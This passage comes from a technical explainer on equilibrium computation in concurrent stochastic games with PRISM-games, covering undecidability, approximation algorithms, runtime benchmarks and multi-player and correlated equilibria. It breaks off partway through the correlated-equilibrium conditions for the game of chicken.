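More memory would not help the tool find the better equilibrium. If a modeller recorded the first round's joint action in the state, the second round would have nine possible states and the profile worth 14 would need no memory. The tool would still pick (D, D) in all nine states, but the better profile requires the worse equilibrium (E, E) in eight of them.

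The same thing happens without a deadline. Suppose action E is removed and the game continues after each round with probability 0.9, so that it lasts ten rounds on average. D is now always better than C within a single round, so the tool picks (D, D) in every iteration, and its values approach 30 for each player. But the players could choose C until somebody chooses D, and D from then on. Each would then get 40, for a sum of 80 instead of 60, and a player who deviates would get 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32.

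The rule for breaking ties between equilibria can lower the sum of the players' payoffs. Suppose the last round of a game has two best equilibria, worth (3, 1) and (1, 3), and in the state before it player 2 can either enter that round or end the game with payoffs (0, 2). PRISM-games breaks the tie in favour of player 1 and stores (3, 1), so player 2 ends the game to get 2 instead of 1, and the sum is 2. If the formula named the two sides in the opposite order, the tool would store (1, 3), player 2 would enter the last round, and the sum would be 4.

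So the tool returns an equilibrium with the largest sum available at each step, given the values already fixed for later steps. The reported sum is a lower bound on the best equilibrium's sum, subject to the numerical error described above if there is no deadline. If the tool finds `max>=12` true, an equilibrium with a sum of at least 12 exists, but if it finds `max>=13` false, a better equilibrium may still exist, as it does in the twice-played game. For costs, the reported sum is an upper bound on the smallest equilibrium sum.

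An upper limit is also easy to compute, by solving an MDP in which one decision-maker controls both sides and maximises the sum of their payoffs. In the twice-played game, this limit is 16. When the two limits agree, the equilibrium is certainly the best one. They agree for the robots that both arrive safely with probability 1, and for the two radio users with two steps, because two probabilities can't add up to more than 2.

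### Asking for an equilibrium with given payoffs

An analyst who suspects that a better equilibrium exists could ask whether the game has a Nash equilibrium in which each player's expected payoff lies in a given range. In the twice-played game, for example, the analyst could require at least 7 for each player. No algorithm can solve this constrained existence problem for every game.

Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026), in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games*, trace this result to a 2011 proof by Michael Ummels and Dominik Wojtczak. The proof starts from two-counter machines, which are programs that store two whole numbers and can only raise them, lower them or test them for zero. These machines can still carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it halts. Ummels and Wojtczak turn any such machine into a game with payoff ranges, where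 knowing whether a suitable equilibrium exists would settle whether the machine halts. An algorithm for the equilibrium problem would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The undecidability proof works with ten players, who can take turns instead of moving simultaneously. Henzinger and Thejaswini add that the games in the proof end with probability 1, so the problem remains undecidable for stopping games. It also remains undecidable if the players cannot randomise or if the game has no chance, but it becomes decidable when both restrictions apply. Brice (2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, notes that the problem is also undecidable for subgame-perfect equilibria, even if players receive rewards only when the game ends.

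Stopping games are no easier, even though long plays are very unlikely in them. Long plays remain possible, and a strategy may react to histories of any length. Because the payoff ranges and the equilibrium condition are exact, an arbitrarily small difference far into the game can change the answer from yes to no, so there is no point at which an algorithm can safely stop searching.

The proof rules out an algorithm that always answers correctly for games with any number of players and any payoff ranges. By itself, it leaves open whether an algorithm exists for games with only two players or two coalitions, the kind described so far.

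### An algorithm for the approximate question

Henzinger and Thejaswini prove that tolerating small differences makes an algorithm possible. Their algorithm answers yes if an exact equilibrium has payoffs in the given ranges, and no if no ε-NE has payoffs within ε of those ranges. In the cases between these two, either answer is acceptable. The algorithm works for stopping games with any number of players, where players receive their payoffs at the end.

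First, it limits how much of the history matters. Let N be the number of states in which the game is still running, and p the smallest nonzero transition probability. From any state, the game ends within N steps with probability at least p^N, so the chance that it is still running after kN steps is at most (1 − p^N)^k, which approaches 0 as k grows. For large enough k, the players can follow any equilibrium for kN steps and then switch to memoryless strategies, whose choices depend only on the current state. The switch hardly affects anyone's payoff or gain from deviating, so the result is still an ε-NE. Henzinger and Thejaswini call the number of steps before the switch the *memory horizon*.

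The horizon can be very long. With payoffs between −1 and 1, ten states, a smallest probability of 0.5 and ε = 0.1, their formula gives about 4,500 blocks of ten steps. Making ε ten times smaller raises this only to about 6,800 blocks, but doubling the number of states to 20 raises it to about 4.6 million blocks of 20 steps. These are worst-case figures, but they show that the exponential cost comes from the number of states.

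Second, the algorithm describes a strategy profile by only two numbers for each player: the player's payoff if everybody follows the profile, and the highest payoff the player could get by changing only its own strategy. These numbers form the profile's *characteristic vector*. A profile is an ε-NE exactly when the second number exceeds the first by at most ε for every player. In the twice-played game, the profile worth 14 has the numbers 7 and 7 for each player. If both players chose C in both rounds no matter what, the numbers would be 8 and 10, because a player could get 5 in each round by choosing D. That profile is therefore not an equilibrium.

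Third, it works backwards, as PRISM-games does, but with a set of vectors in each state instead of one pair of values. To build a vector for the current step, the algorithm chooses probabilities for the players' actions and, for every joint action and next state, one vector from the next state's set. It can choose a good continuation after one joint action and a bad one after another, which is how it represents punishment. In the twice-played game, both (D, D) and (E, E) stay available for the second round, so the combination worth 14 isn't lost. (Since the payoffs have to come at the end, the states would record what happened in the first round.)

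The sets can contain infinitely many vectors, so the algorithm divides the space of vectors into small cubes and keeps every cube that contains a reachable vector. Rounding to a cube introduces a small error at every step, so the cubes have to be small enough that the total error over the whole horizon doesn't change the answer. The algorithm decides whether to keep a cube by solving a system of polynomial equations and inequalities.

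The running time grows exponentially with the size of the game, but only polynomially with the number of digits in ε. Henzinger and Thejaswini also prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for such problems. The lower bound holds even for turn-based games, and both bounds still apply if the players are not allowed to randomise. It is not known whether an algorithm could solve the problem with polynomial memory, or whether the approximate problem is decidable in games that may never end. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unknown how the method would perform on a model like the robot grid.

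### What changes if strategies have no memory

Another way to make the exact question decidable is to allow only memoryless (stationary) strategies. An equilibrium then consists of a finite list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. The payoffs and the equilibrium condition become polynomial equations and inequalities in these probabilities, and algorithms can decide whether such a system has a solution.

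Asadi, Brice and Thejaswini (2025), in *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games*, study this version for turn-based games. They credit Hansen and Sølvsten (2020) with showing that the exact question is ∃ℝ-complete, or exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. One reason for the difficulty is the probabilities an equilibrium may require. With four players, they may be irrational, so a computer can't write them as fractions. Asadi and colleagues also construct a five-player game in which an equilibrium that meets the constraints requires doubly exponentially small probabilities, such as 1/2^(2ⁿ), where n grows with the size of the game. For n = 10, that number has more than 300 zeros after the decimal point.

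For the approximate question, Asadi and colleagues avoid both problems by using floating-point numbers, which store a number's size separately from its digits. They prove that if a suitable exact equilibrium exists, rounding its probabilities to floating-point numbers gives a suitable ε-NE with a short description. The algorithm guesses such a description and then uses an MDP for each player to check whether any deviation gains more than ε. This places the question in NP^NP, the class of problems solvable by a guess followed by a check that may need a solver for NP problems. They also show that the question is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for all cases is unlikely.

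Restricting players to memoryless strategies can exclude the equilibria of interest. Alluwaym and colleagues point to turn-based stochastic games in which each player wants to reach a target and no memoryless equilibrium exists. They prove that memoryless subgame-perfect equilibria always exist in turn-based games without chance where players want to reach some states or avoid others, and they give a polynomial-time algorithm to construct one. These games lack the concurrent moves and chance that define CSGs.

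Henzinger and Thejaswini also object on practical grounds that a memoryless robot has to behave the same way every time it returns to a location, which makes little sense if its task has several stages. The modeller can add the robot's memory to the state, but this makes the game much larger.

### Players who look only at the best or worst case

The remaining option is to change what the players optimize. In an *extreme risk-sensitive equilibrium*, pessimistic players judge a strategy profile by the worst payoff that has a nonzero probability, and optimistic players by the best, instead of by the expected payoff. As in a Nash equilibrium, no player can improve its own measure by deviating alone.

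If both radio users transmit at once, each succeeds with probability 0.25, which a pessimist values at 0 and an optimist at 1. When they have two steps, transmitting together is therefore an equilibrium for two optimists, who think they can't do better, but not for two pessimists, because a user who waits for the other to finish is certain to succeed.

Henzinger and Thejaswini prove that the constrained existence problem for these equilibria is NP-complete in concurrent stopping games, and their result requires no approximation. Brice had shown the same for turn-based games, where the problem can be solved in polynomial time if all players are optimists.

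The problem is easier because it depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on their exact probabilities. Players may still need memory, for example to remember which pessimists have already had a chance of ending up with their worst acceptable payoff, since a pessimist who could avoid that payoff altogether would deviate. Henzinger and Thejaswini show that the memory needed grows only polynomially with the size of the game, so an algorithm can guess a complete strategy profile and check it quickly by testing which final states the players can reach.

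The difficult part of the proof concerns how the other players punish one who deviates. They have to act together and may need to randomise, but unlike a merged coalition in PRISM-games, they can't coordinate their random choices. Henzinger and Thejaswini rely on a recent result that memoryless strategies are enough for a team to punish a deviator, even when the team's members randomise separately.

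The drawback is that players can't distinguish a likely disaster from a remote one. On the robot grid, a pessimistic robot would treat a 1% risk of a crash as seriously as a 90% risk. Henzinger and Thejaswini call these preferences a strong idealisation and suggest a milder measure, value at risk, under which a player ignores bad outcomes whose total probability is below a chosen level. It is an open question whether the problem remains decidable for that measure.

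## How does running time grow with the number of states and actions?

PRISM-games does not attempt the undecidable search for an equilibrium with given payoffs. It solves one small game in every state at every iteration, so its running time is roughly

number of states × number of iterations × time to solve one state's game.

Running time also includes two smaller parts, building the model and solving the MDPs that the tool switches to when one side's outcome is final. For a 16-by-16 grid where each robot minimises its expected number of steps, Kwiatkowska and colleagues report 12 seconds for building the model, 12 for solving the MDPs and 3,272 for solving the bimatrix games.

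The time to solve a single game depends on how many actions each side has. Merging players into one side multiplies their numbers of actions, so three players with four actions each become one player with 64.

### Solving one state's game

A zero-sum property requires one linear program per state, and each program grows only modestly with the number of actions. He and Parker note that some algorithms solve such programs in polynomial time. PRISM-games uses the simplex method, which can take exponential time in the worst case but is fast on average.

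To compute an equilibrium, the tool has to find every equilibrium of the bimatrix game by searching the pairs of supports. A player with n actions has 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports, since each action is either in or out and at least one must be in. If both players have n actions, there are (2ⁿ − 1)² pairs, which is 65,025 for eight actions each and more than 4.2 billion for sixteen.

There is a limit to how much a better search method would help. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite a proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a bimatrix game has an equilibrium that gives each player at least a certain payoff. They also cite games in which the number of equilibria grows exponentially with the size of the game. Any method that lists all equilibria therefore takes exponential time on some games.

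To measure running time, they used GAMUT, a program that generates games of many standard types. They gave the games to two SMT solvers, Yices and Z3, and stopped any run that took more than two hours. The table shows the times for Yices, the faster solver, followed by the number of equilibria it found.

| Actions of each player | Pairs of supports | Covariant | Random | Majority voting | Dispersion |
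|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 225 | 0.04 s; 3 | 0.04 s; 3 | 0.05 s; 15 | 0.05 s; 51 |
| 8 | 65,025 | 0.3 s; 13 | 0.4 s; 13 | 0.5 s; 433 | 1.8 s; 6,051 |
| 12 | 16,769,025 | 8.3 s; 15 | 45.6 s; 27 | 9.9 s; 3,585 | 6,368 s; 523,251 |
| 16 | 4,294,836,225 | 765 s; 103 | 2,370 s; 81 | 533 s; 61,441 | not reported |

In a covariant game, the payoffs are random, and the two players' payoffs in the same cell are correlated. In a majority voting game, players vote for candidates and care only about who wins. In a dispersion game, players do best by choosing different actions.

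The solver scales much better than checking every pair of supports. From 8 to 16 actions, the number of pairs grows by a factor of about 66,000, but the time for covariant games grows by a factor of about 2,500. That growth would still make computing equilibria impractical in a model with many actions. In a model with 1,000 states that needs 10 iterations and has a covariant game in every state, solving the games would take about 50 minutes with 8 actions on each side, 23 hours with 12, and almost three months with 16.

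Running time depends on more than the number of equilibria. The majority voting game with 16 actions has 61,441 equilibria, and Yices found them all in under nine minutes. The random game of the same size has only 81 but took about 40 minutes, most of which the solver spent determining where equilibria do and don't exist. The dispersion game takes only about 12 milliseconds per equilibrium on average, but it has half a million of them. The benchmark gives a single time for each type and size, so it doesn't show how much the time varies between games of the same type and size.

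### Indifferent players and dominated actions

Dispersion games have so many equilibria because the players are often indifferent, meaning that several actions give them the same payoff. If the two players use sets of actions that don't overlap, they never choose the same action, so both get their best possible payoff and neither can gain by deviating. This holds for any mixture of those actions, so every pair of supports without an action in common contains an equilibrium.

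Each of the 12 actions can belong to player 1's support, player 2's support or neither, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 combinations. In 8,191 of them, at least one player has no action, which leaves 523,250 equilibria. There is one more equilibrium, in which both players choose among all 12 actions with equal probability, so the total is 523,251, the number that Yices found.

If the players minimise the same payoffs instead of maximising them, they want to choose the same action. Each non-empty set of actions then gives one equilibrium, in which both players randomise equally over that set. With 12 actions there are 4,095 equilibria, and Yices took 6 seconds, compared with 6,368 when the players maximised the payoffs.

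Kwiatkowska and colleagues identify indifference as a particular problem for performance, because the solver must find every resulting equilibrium, and each one adds a constraint to the next problem it solves.

Discarding a dominated action, one that is always worse than another, roughly halves the player's number of supports. If the tool can discard 4 of 16 actions for each player, the number of support pairs falls from 4.3 billion to 17 million. This helps least when players are often indifferent between actions, because the tool must keep an action that is sometimes just as good as the other.

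Santos found that setting up variables for a linear program or an SMT problem can take considerable time, and PRISM-games has to give the solver a new problem for every state. The tool therefore starts by setting up enough variables for the largest game in the model, then reuses them.

### States and iterations on the robot grid

The robots from the first section make it possible to separate the three factors, because neither robot ever has more than three actions. Each game therefore has at most 49 pairs of supports, so no single game can be very hard. But the number of states grows quickly. On a grid with side l, the model has (l² − 1)² + 1 states, so doubling the side multiplies the number of states by about 16.

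When a property has a deadline, the deadline fixes the number of iterations. Otherwise, the number depends on how quickly the values converge, and for zero-sum properties it can be exponential in the worst case. On the robot grid, it grows roughly in proportion to the grid's side length, because the robots have further to travel.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues timed a two-robot game on grids of different sizes, using a 2.1 GHz Intel Xeon processor. In the zero-sum version, one robot minimises its expected number of steps while the other tries to delay it. In the nonzero-sum version, each robot minimises its own expected number of steps. The zero-sum computation runs value iteration twice, first with a small positive reward in place of every zero and then with the true rewards, and the iteration counts in the table are totals for both passes. The times exclude solving the MDPs and other preparatory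 steps.

| Side | States | Zero-sum iterations | Zero-sum time | Nonzero-sum iterations | Nonzero-sum time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 226 | 19 | 0.1 s | 8 | 0.2 s |
| 8 | 3,970 | 29 | 4.1 s | 15 | 10.3 s |
| 12 | 20,450 | 39 | 23.2 s | 23 | 227.7 s |
| 16 | 65,026 | 48 | 96.5 s | 28 | 3,272 s |
| 24 | 330,626 | 67 | 744.7 s | not reported | not reported |

When the grid's side grows from 8 to 16, the number of states grows by a factor of 16.4 and the number of zero-sum iterations by a factor of 1.7, so the tool solves about 27 times as many games. Running time grows by a factor of 23.5. The average time per game, which is the running time divided by the product of states and iterations, stays between 0.029 and 0.036 milliseconds on every grid from side 8 to side 24. The numbers of states and iterations therefore explain essentially all of the growth.

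For the nonzero-sum property, the number of games accounts for much less of the increase in running time. The number of iterations grows from 15 to 28, so the tool has to solve about 31 times as many games as on the smaller grid. But the computation takes 3,272 seconds, about 318 times as long, because the average time per game also rises about tenfold, from 0.17 to 1.8 milliseconds.

Part of the growth comes from the edges of the grid. A robot that has reached one of the two edges next to its goal has only one way forward, while elsewhere it has three. Both robots have three moves in 58% of the states on the 8-by-8 grid and in 77% on the 16-by-16 grid. Even if all the time went into those states, the edges would account for a factor of only 1.3, leaving a factor of about 8 unexplained.

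Kwiatkowska and colleagues don't explain the rest of the slowdown, so any explanation has to be inferred from their timings. Model size is an unlikely cause, because the zero-sum computation uses the same states and transitions and doesn't slow down. The SMT solver probably takes up the extra time. One possible reason is that robots on a larger grid are more often too far apart to affect each other, and if several routes are equally quick, a table can have many equilibria instead of one. Another is that the solver may become slower as it handles more problems in a single run. Separating the two effects would require the number of equilibria per game, which the paper reports for the GAMUT games but not for the robots.

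Time per game rises in the same way for a nested formula that Kwiatkowska and colleagues checked. The inner part of the formula identifies the states in which the robots have an equilibrium with a total of at most five expected steps. Its time per game rises from 0.31 milliseconds on a grid of side 8 to 1.84 milliseconds on a grid of side 16. On the larger grid, the inner part takes 4,664 seconds and the outer part 25 seconds. The outer part is fast because it puts both robots on the same team. The time to check a nested formula is the sum of the times for its parts, so one equilibrium inside a formula can account for almost all of the time.

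Running time also depends on the payoffs in the tables. If each robot on the 16-by-16 grid maximises its probability of arriving safely within 16 steps, the tool solves the games in 22 seconds, or about 0.02 milliseconds per game. That is roughly one eightieth of the time per game for expected steps, with the same states and actions. This is probably because the journey takes at least 15 steps, so a robot that falls behind can no longer arrive in time and many of the games become trivial. With a 24-by-24 grid and 24 steps, however, the time per game is 8 times as long, again with no such rise for the zero-sum property.

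Deadlines also increase the MDPs' share of the running time, since the tool has to solve them for every number of remaining steps. On the 16-by-16 grid with 16 steps, solving the MDPs takes 35 seconds, longer than solving the games.

### The cost of a step counter

If only one of the two objectives has a deadline, the tool has to add a step counter to the state, because its iterations don't correspond to time in the game. When both have deadlines, it doesn't need the counter because it can work out the remaining steps from the iteration number.

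Suppose robot 1 has to arrive within k steps and robot 2 has unlimited time. On the 8-by-8 grid, adding a step counter raises the number of states from 3,970 to 36,773 if k is 8, and to 67,525 if k is 16. This is slightly less than one copy of the original states for each value of the counter, since the robots can't reach every position at every step.

| Side | Deadline of robot 1 | States with counter | Iterations | Time to solve the games |
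|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 1,923 | 21 | 3.3 s |
| 4 | 16 | 3,491 | 21 | 12.0 s |
| 8 | 8 | 36,773 | 34 | 77.2 s |
| 8 | 16 | 67,525 | 35 | 3,513 s |

Checking the games on the 8-by-8 grid takes 1 second when both robots have a deadline of 8 steps. Removing robot 2's deadline raises this to 77 seconds, so a seemingly small change to the property can make checking take much longer.

Doubling robot 1's deadline on that grid almost doubles the number of states and hardly changes the number of iterations, but the running time grows by a factor of 45. As with expected steps, most of the increase comes from the time per game, which grows by a factor of about 24. On the 4-by-4 grid, doubling the deadline only doubles the time per game.

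Adding a counter doesn't always make a model impractical. In another case study, two mobile phone users decide when to strengthen their signals, which drains their batteries. One user maximises the quality of its transmissions until its battery is empty, and the other maximises quality over 20 steps. With the counter, the largest version has 3.8 million states and 29 million transitions. Solving its games takes 847 seconds, and solving its MDPs takes 499. Each user has at most two actions, so no game has more than nine pairs of supports, and 20 iterations are enough.

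### How large a model can be

Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that the tool can check models with more than 3 million states and almost 18 million transitions within two hours if the players rarely have a real choice. If they have choices in almost all states, the limit for the same time is hundreds of thousands of states for zero-sum properties and tens of thousands for nonzero-sum ones.

The model with more than 3 million states describes Aloha, a protocol in which devices that transmit at the same time wait a random time before retrying. Each side has an average of 1.00 actions per state (rounded), so almost every game is trivial. The zero-sum property takes 641 iterations over both passes, many more than for any robot grid, but solving the games takes only 3,836 seconds. That is less than 0.002 milliseconds per state and iteration, compared with about 0.03 for the robots.

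The robot models fit the limits for models with many choices. Checking the zero-sum property for expected steps still takes far less than two hours at 330,626 states, while checking the nonzero-sum property takes 55 minutes at 65,026 states. If the number of iterations keeps growing at the same pace and the time per game stays the same, checking the nonzero-sum property on the 24-by-24 grid would take between six and seven hours. This extrapolation is probably optimistic, since the time per game has risen with every increase in size so far.

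The limits are rules of thumb, however. The phone users' nonzero-sum game has 3.8 million states, and the users have a choice in most of them, but the tool solves it in less than 25 minutes. A nonzero-sum property on the 24-by-24 robot grid takes 29 minutes if both robots have 24 steps. The largest number of actions on each side and the kind of objective are therefore a better guide to running time than the number of states alone. He and Parker also conclude that time seems to depend more on the number of actions than on the number of states.

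Simultaneous moves account for much of the running time. In the slides *PRISM-games*, Parker (2024), one of the tool's developers, puts the limit for CSGs at about 3 million states for zero-sum properties and 2 million for equilibria, but describes turn-based games with 10 million states as easy to solve. He says the main bottleneck for zero-sum CSGs is solving a linear program in every state at every iteration.

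Modelling choices also affect a model's size. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report large performance gains over their earlier versions, partly from a faster SMT solver and partly from smaller models. The earlier modelling language couldn't update several players' variables from one joint probability distribution, so modellers had to add intermediate states that are no longer needed.

### Newer measurements

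In 2026, He and Parker timed ordinary CSGs again on a 3.2 GHz Apple M1 processor, as a baseline for their interval games. For one robot's expected number of steps against a hostile opponent, solving the games took 2.4 seconds on the 8-by-8 grid and 16.1 seconds on the 12-by-12 grid, compared with 4.1 and 23.2 seconds in 2020. The time per game was again almost the same on both grids, about 0.02 milliseconds.

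Checking nonzero-sum properties also became faster. With deadlines of 12 steps on the 12-by-12 grid, the whole computation took 8.6 seconds instead of 12.1. With a deadline of 16 steps for one robot only, the 4-by-4 grid took 2.1 seconds instead of 12.3, and the number of iterations fell from 21 to 14. The robot timings stop at the 12-by-12 grid, so they don't show whether the newer tool avoids the steep rise at 16-by-16.

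One zero-sum model, in which a user requests services from providers that share information about how trustworthy the user is, became much slower to solve. The largest version has 714,849 states, and solving its games took 6,762 seconds in 2020 and 39,082 seconds in 2026, despite the newer processor. Most of the difference comes from the number of iterations over both passes, which rose from 30 to 129. He and Parker don't comment on the change, but they do say that a larger substitute for the zero rewards in the first pass makes the values converge in fewer iterations, at the risk of a less accurate result.

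The largest models in He and Parker's benchmark that finished within two hours for zero-sum properties have just over 2 million states and about 10 million transitions. These are no larger than the largest in 2020, but He and Parker reused the older benchmarks and were not trying to find the largest ordinary CSG that the tool can solve.

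## What changes with three or more players, or with a correlated equilibrium?

Every timing in the previous section comes from a game with two sides. When three or more players each pursue their own goal, the payoff tables grow and the conditions for an equilibrium are no longer linear.

If n players have k actions each, a state has kⁿ joint actions, and the transition function needs an entry for each. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions. Henzinger and Thejaswini point out that if at most c players have more than one action in any state, each state has at most kᶜ joint actions, however many players the game has.

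### Grouping players into two coalitions

Grouping the players into two coalitions doesn't shrink the table. Five players with three actions each have 243 joint actions. If two of them face the other three, the table has 9 rows and 27 columns, which is again 243 cells.

Grouping makes the table easier to solve. If the coalitions have opposite goals, one linear program with ten unknowns (nine probabilities and the value) is enough. If each coalition has its own goal, the tool can still use the linear conditions for two players, but it has about 69 billion pairs of supports to search, compared with 16,807 combinations for five separate players. Grouping therefore saves the most time for zero-sum properties and for coalitions with few joint actions.

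In return, a coalition's members have to share an objective and, like the merged radio users, their random choices. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) shows the value of sharing random choices with an example in which two robots have to get through a guarded door. In each round, each robot crosses or hides, and the guard scans one of them. If both cross at once, they break in the narrow doorway and the team fails for good. If only one crosses, it gets through unless the guard is scanning it, in which case the team can try again.

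With a shared coin, the robots can pick one of them at random to cross in each round. The guard guesses wrong half the time, so the team succeeds with probability 1, after two rounds on average. Without a shared coin, success is never certain. If only one robot might cross in a given round, the guard scans that one, and if both might, they sometimes cross together. Suppose each robot crosses with probability ε, independently of the other. The team then succeeds with probability

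ε(1 − ε) / (ε(1 − ε) + ε²) = 1 − ε.

A small ε brings the team's probability of success close to 1 but requires many rounds. With ε = 0.01, the team succeeds with probability 0.99 and needs 100 rounds on average.

Separate randomness also makes the analysis harder. Deciding whether a team can get arbitrarily close to certain success takes polynomial time if its members share randomness, but Brice and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete if they don't. In *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (2026), Brice, Henzinger and colleagues prove that deciding whether a team without shared randomness can exceed a given probability of success is NP-hard. *Dicey Games* (2026) covers teams that share only some randomness, such as a team of three in which each pair has its own private die.

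### Why three players make the conditions nonlinear

If the coalitions' assumptions don't hold, each player needs its own objective. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) extended PRISM-games to any number of sides.

Suppose player 2 plays action b with probability q_b. In a two-player game, player 1's expected payoff from action a is Σ q_b · u₁(a, b), which is linear in the unknown probabilities. If a third player plays action c with probability r_c, the expected payoff becomes Σ q_b · r_c · u₁(a, b, c), which contains products of unknowns. The labelled polytopes that avoid such products for two players no longer help, because each player's best response now depends on two other strategies.

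A three-player prisoner's dilemma from the 2020 paper shows the effect. Each player gets 7 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. A lone defector gets 9 and the others 3 each, while two defectors get 5 each and the cooperator gets 0. If the other two players cooperate with probabilities q and r, a player gains

1 + q + r − qr

by defecting instead of cooperating. This is always at least 1, so the only equilibrium is for everybody to defect. In a game with a mixed equilibrium, the solver has to find probabilities that make several such expressions equal to zero at the same time.

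### Searching one support at a time

The 2020 method fixes the set of actions that each player uses, and looks for an equilibrium with exactly those sets:

1. Remove dominated actions and list all combinations of supports. With |Aᵢ| actions for player i, there are ∏(2^|Aᵢ| − 1) of them.
2. For each combination, write down the conditions for an equilibrium. All actions a player uses must give it the same payoff, no unused action may give it more, and the probabilities must be positive and add up to 1.
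3. Give the SMT solver Z3 20 milliseconds to prove that the conditions have no solution. If it succeeds, discard the combination.
4. Pass the remaining combinations to Ipopt, a nonlinear optimiser, which looks for the solution with the largest sum of payoffs.

The tool works on several combinations in parallel and keeps the best equilibrium it finds. Ipopt is a local optimiser, so on a nonlinear problem it can stop at a suboptimal solution. The result is therefore less certain than for two players, where the SMT solver checks all possibilities.

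Kwiatkowska and colleagues timed the method on random games of the same types as in their two-player benchmark.

| Game | Players | Actions each | Combinations | Left for Ipopt | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 3 | 4 | 3,375 | 139 | 18.9 s |
| Majority voting | 3 | 5 | 29,791 | 3,541 | 336.5 s |
| Covariant | 3 | 3 | 343 | 39 | 7.6 s |
| Covariant | 3 | 4 | 3,375 | 887 | 203.8 s |
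| Covariant | 3 | 5 | 29,791 | 15,520 | 5,801 s |
| Covariant | 5 | 3 | 16,807 | 10,207 | 5,002 s |

The linear method solved a two-player covariant game with eight actions each in 0.3 seconds. The three-player game with four actions each took almost 700 times as long, even though it has about a twentieth as many support combinations. Z3 rules out most combinations in small games, but in the largest covariant games it runs out of time on more than half.

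In a stochastic game with three sides, the tool can also no longer switch to an MDP when one side's outcome is final, because the other two still have different goals and the finished side can influence both. If the finished side joined one of them, that one would gain extra power. The tool therefore keeps all three sides in the game, records which have finished, and fixes their payoffs. A finished side is indifferent between all its actions, which tends to produce many equilibria.

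### Secret sharing

Kwiatkowska and colleagues applied the method to a protocol in which three agents each hold a share of a secret and need all three shares to reconstruct it. In every round, each agent flips a coin that lands heads with probability α. An agent that gets heads is supposed to send its share to the others. The agents then reveal their coins. The game ends when everyone has the secret or someone has cheated by withholding a share. Otherwise, a new round begins with new shares.

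An agent gets 1 if all three learn the secret, 1.5 if it learns the secret with one other agent, 2 if it alone does, and 0 if nobody does. According to the protocol's theory, a rational agent facing two honest ones gains from cheating only if

(2α² + 0 · (1 − α)²) / (α² + (1 − α)²) > 1,

which simplifies to α > 0.5. The model checker agreed with this threshold. When one of the honest agents could also fail, with probability 0.2, cheating already paid from α = 0.4.

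The running time depends mainly on how many agents are rational, meaning they have a choice. With up to ten rounds and one rational agent, the model has 4,279 states and the check takes 0.6 seconds. With two rational agents it has 8,525 states and takes 26 seconds, and with three it has 17,017 states and takes 96 seconds. From one rational agent to three, the number of states grows fourfold, but the time grows more than a hundredfold.

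### The public good game

In the other study, each player starts with some capital and decides every month whether to invest none, half or all of it. The game multiplies the total investment by a factor f and divides the result equally among the players.

With three players, each euro invested returns f/3 euros to the investor. If f = 2 and the game lasts one month, investing loses money whatever the others do, so nobody invests, although all three would gain if everyone invested everything. At f = 3, Kwiatkowska and colleagues list two equilibria, one in which everybody invests nothing and one in which everybody invests everything. But an investment then returns exactly what it cost, so no player can gain by changing its choice, and every combination of investments is an equilibrium. The SWNE is still the one in which everybody invests everything.

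The same arithmetic applies to several months. If f is below 3, investing never pays in the last month, and by backward induction it doesn't pay earlier either. Yet Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that players begin to invest in some months as f rises above 2. Some detail of their model must explain this, perhaps rounding the capital to whole units.

They also compared the game with three separate players to a version in which players 2 and 3 form a coalition against player 1. The coalition invests at lower values of f, and player 1 shares the proceeds without investing in the final month. This makes sense because each euro the coalition invests returns 2f/3 to it, which is a profit once f exceeds 1.5. Merging players to save time can therefore change the behaviour that the analysis predicts.

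| Players | Months | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 758 | 7.8 s |
| 3 | 3 | 16,337 | 110 s |
| 3 | 4 | 279,182 | 1,459 s |
| 4 | 2 | 6,644 | 7.1 s |
| 4 | 3 | 399,980 | 100 s |
| 5 | 1 | 245 | 2.4 s |
| 5 | 2 | 59,294 | 2,291 s |

The five-player game with one month has 245 states and 243 joint actions. Adding a second month raises the time from 2.4 seconds to 38 minutes, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues report no result for a third. All their models finished within two hours, including a four-player model of Aloha with almost 1.5 million states. They say the main limitation as the number of players increases is the time needed to solve the one-shot games.

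### Correlated equilibria

In a *correlated equilibrium* (CE), which Robert Aumann proposed in 1974, players need not randomise independently. A joint action is drawn at random from a known distribution, and each player receives its own part as a recommendation. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying its recommendation while the others obey theirs.

Let p(α) be the probability that the signal selects the joint action α. For every player i, every action a that the signal may recommend to i, and every alternative a′, the condition is

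Σ (uᵢ(a, β) − uᵢ(a′, β)) · p(a, β) ≥ 0,

where β runs over the joint actions of the other players. In words, a player who receives the recommendation a, and therefore knows something about what the others will do, doesn't gain by playing a′ instead.

This condition is linear for any number of players, because the payoffs are known numbers and only the probabilities p(α) are unknown. The sum of the players' expected payoffs is also linear, so one linear program finds the correlated equilibrium with the largest sum. A Nash equilibrium has to meet the same conditions, but p(α) must also be the product of separate probabilities, one for each player, which makes the problem nonlinear.

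In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. Each pair of payoffs below lists driver 1's first.

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Driver 1 goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and their payoffs sum to 9. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67, so the sum is about 9.33. The third is the SWNE because it has the highest sum, even though the drivers crash with probability 1/9.

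For a correlated equilibrium, let a be the probability that the signal tells both drivers to swerve, b that it tells only driver 1 to swerve, c that it tells only driver 2 to swerve, and d that it tells both to go straight. The four conditions are:

- a ≤ 2b (driver 1 obeys when told to swerve)
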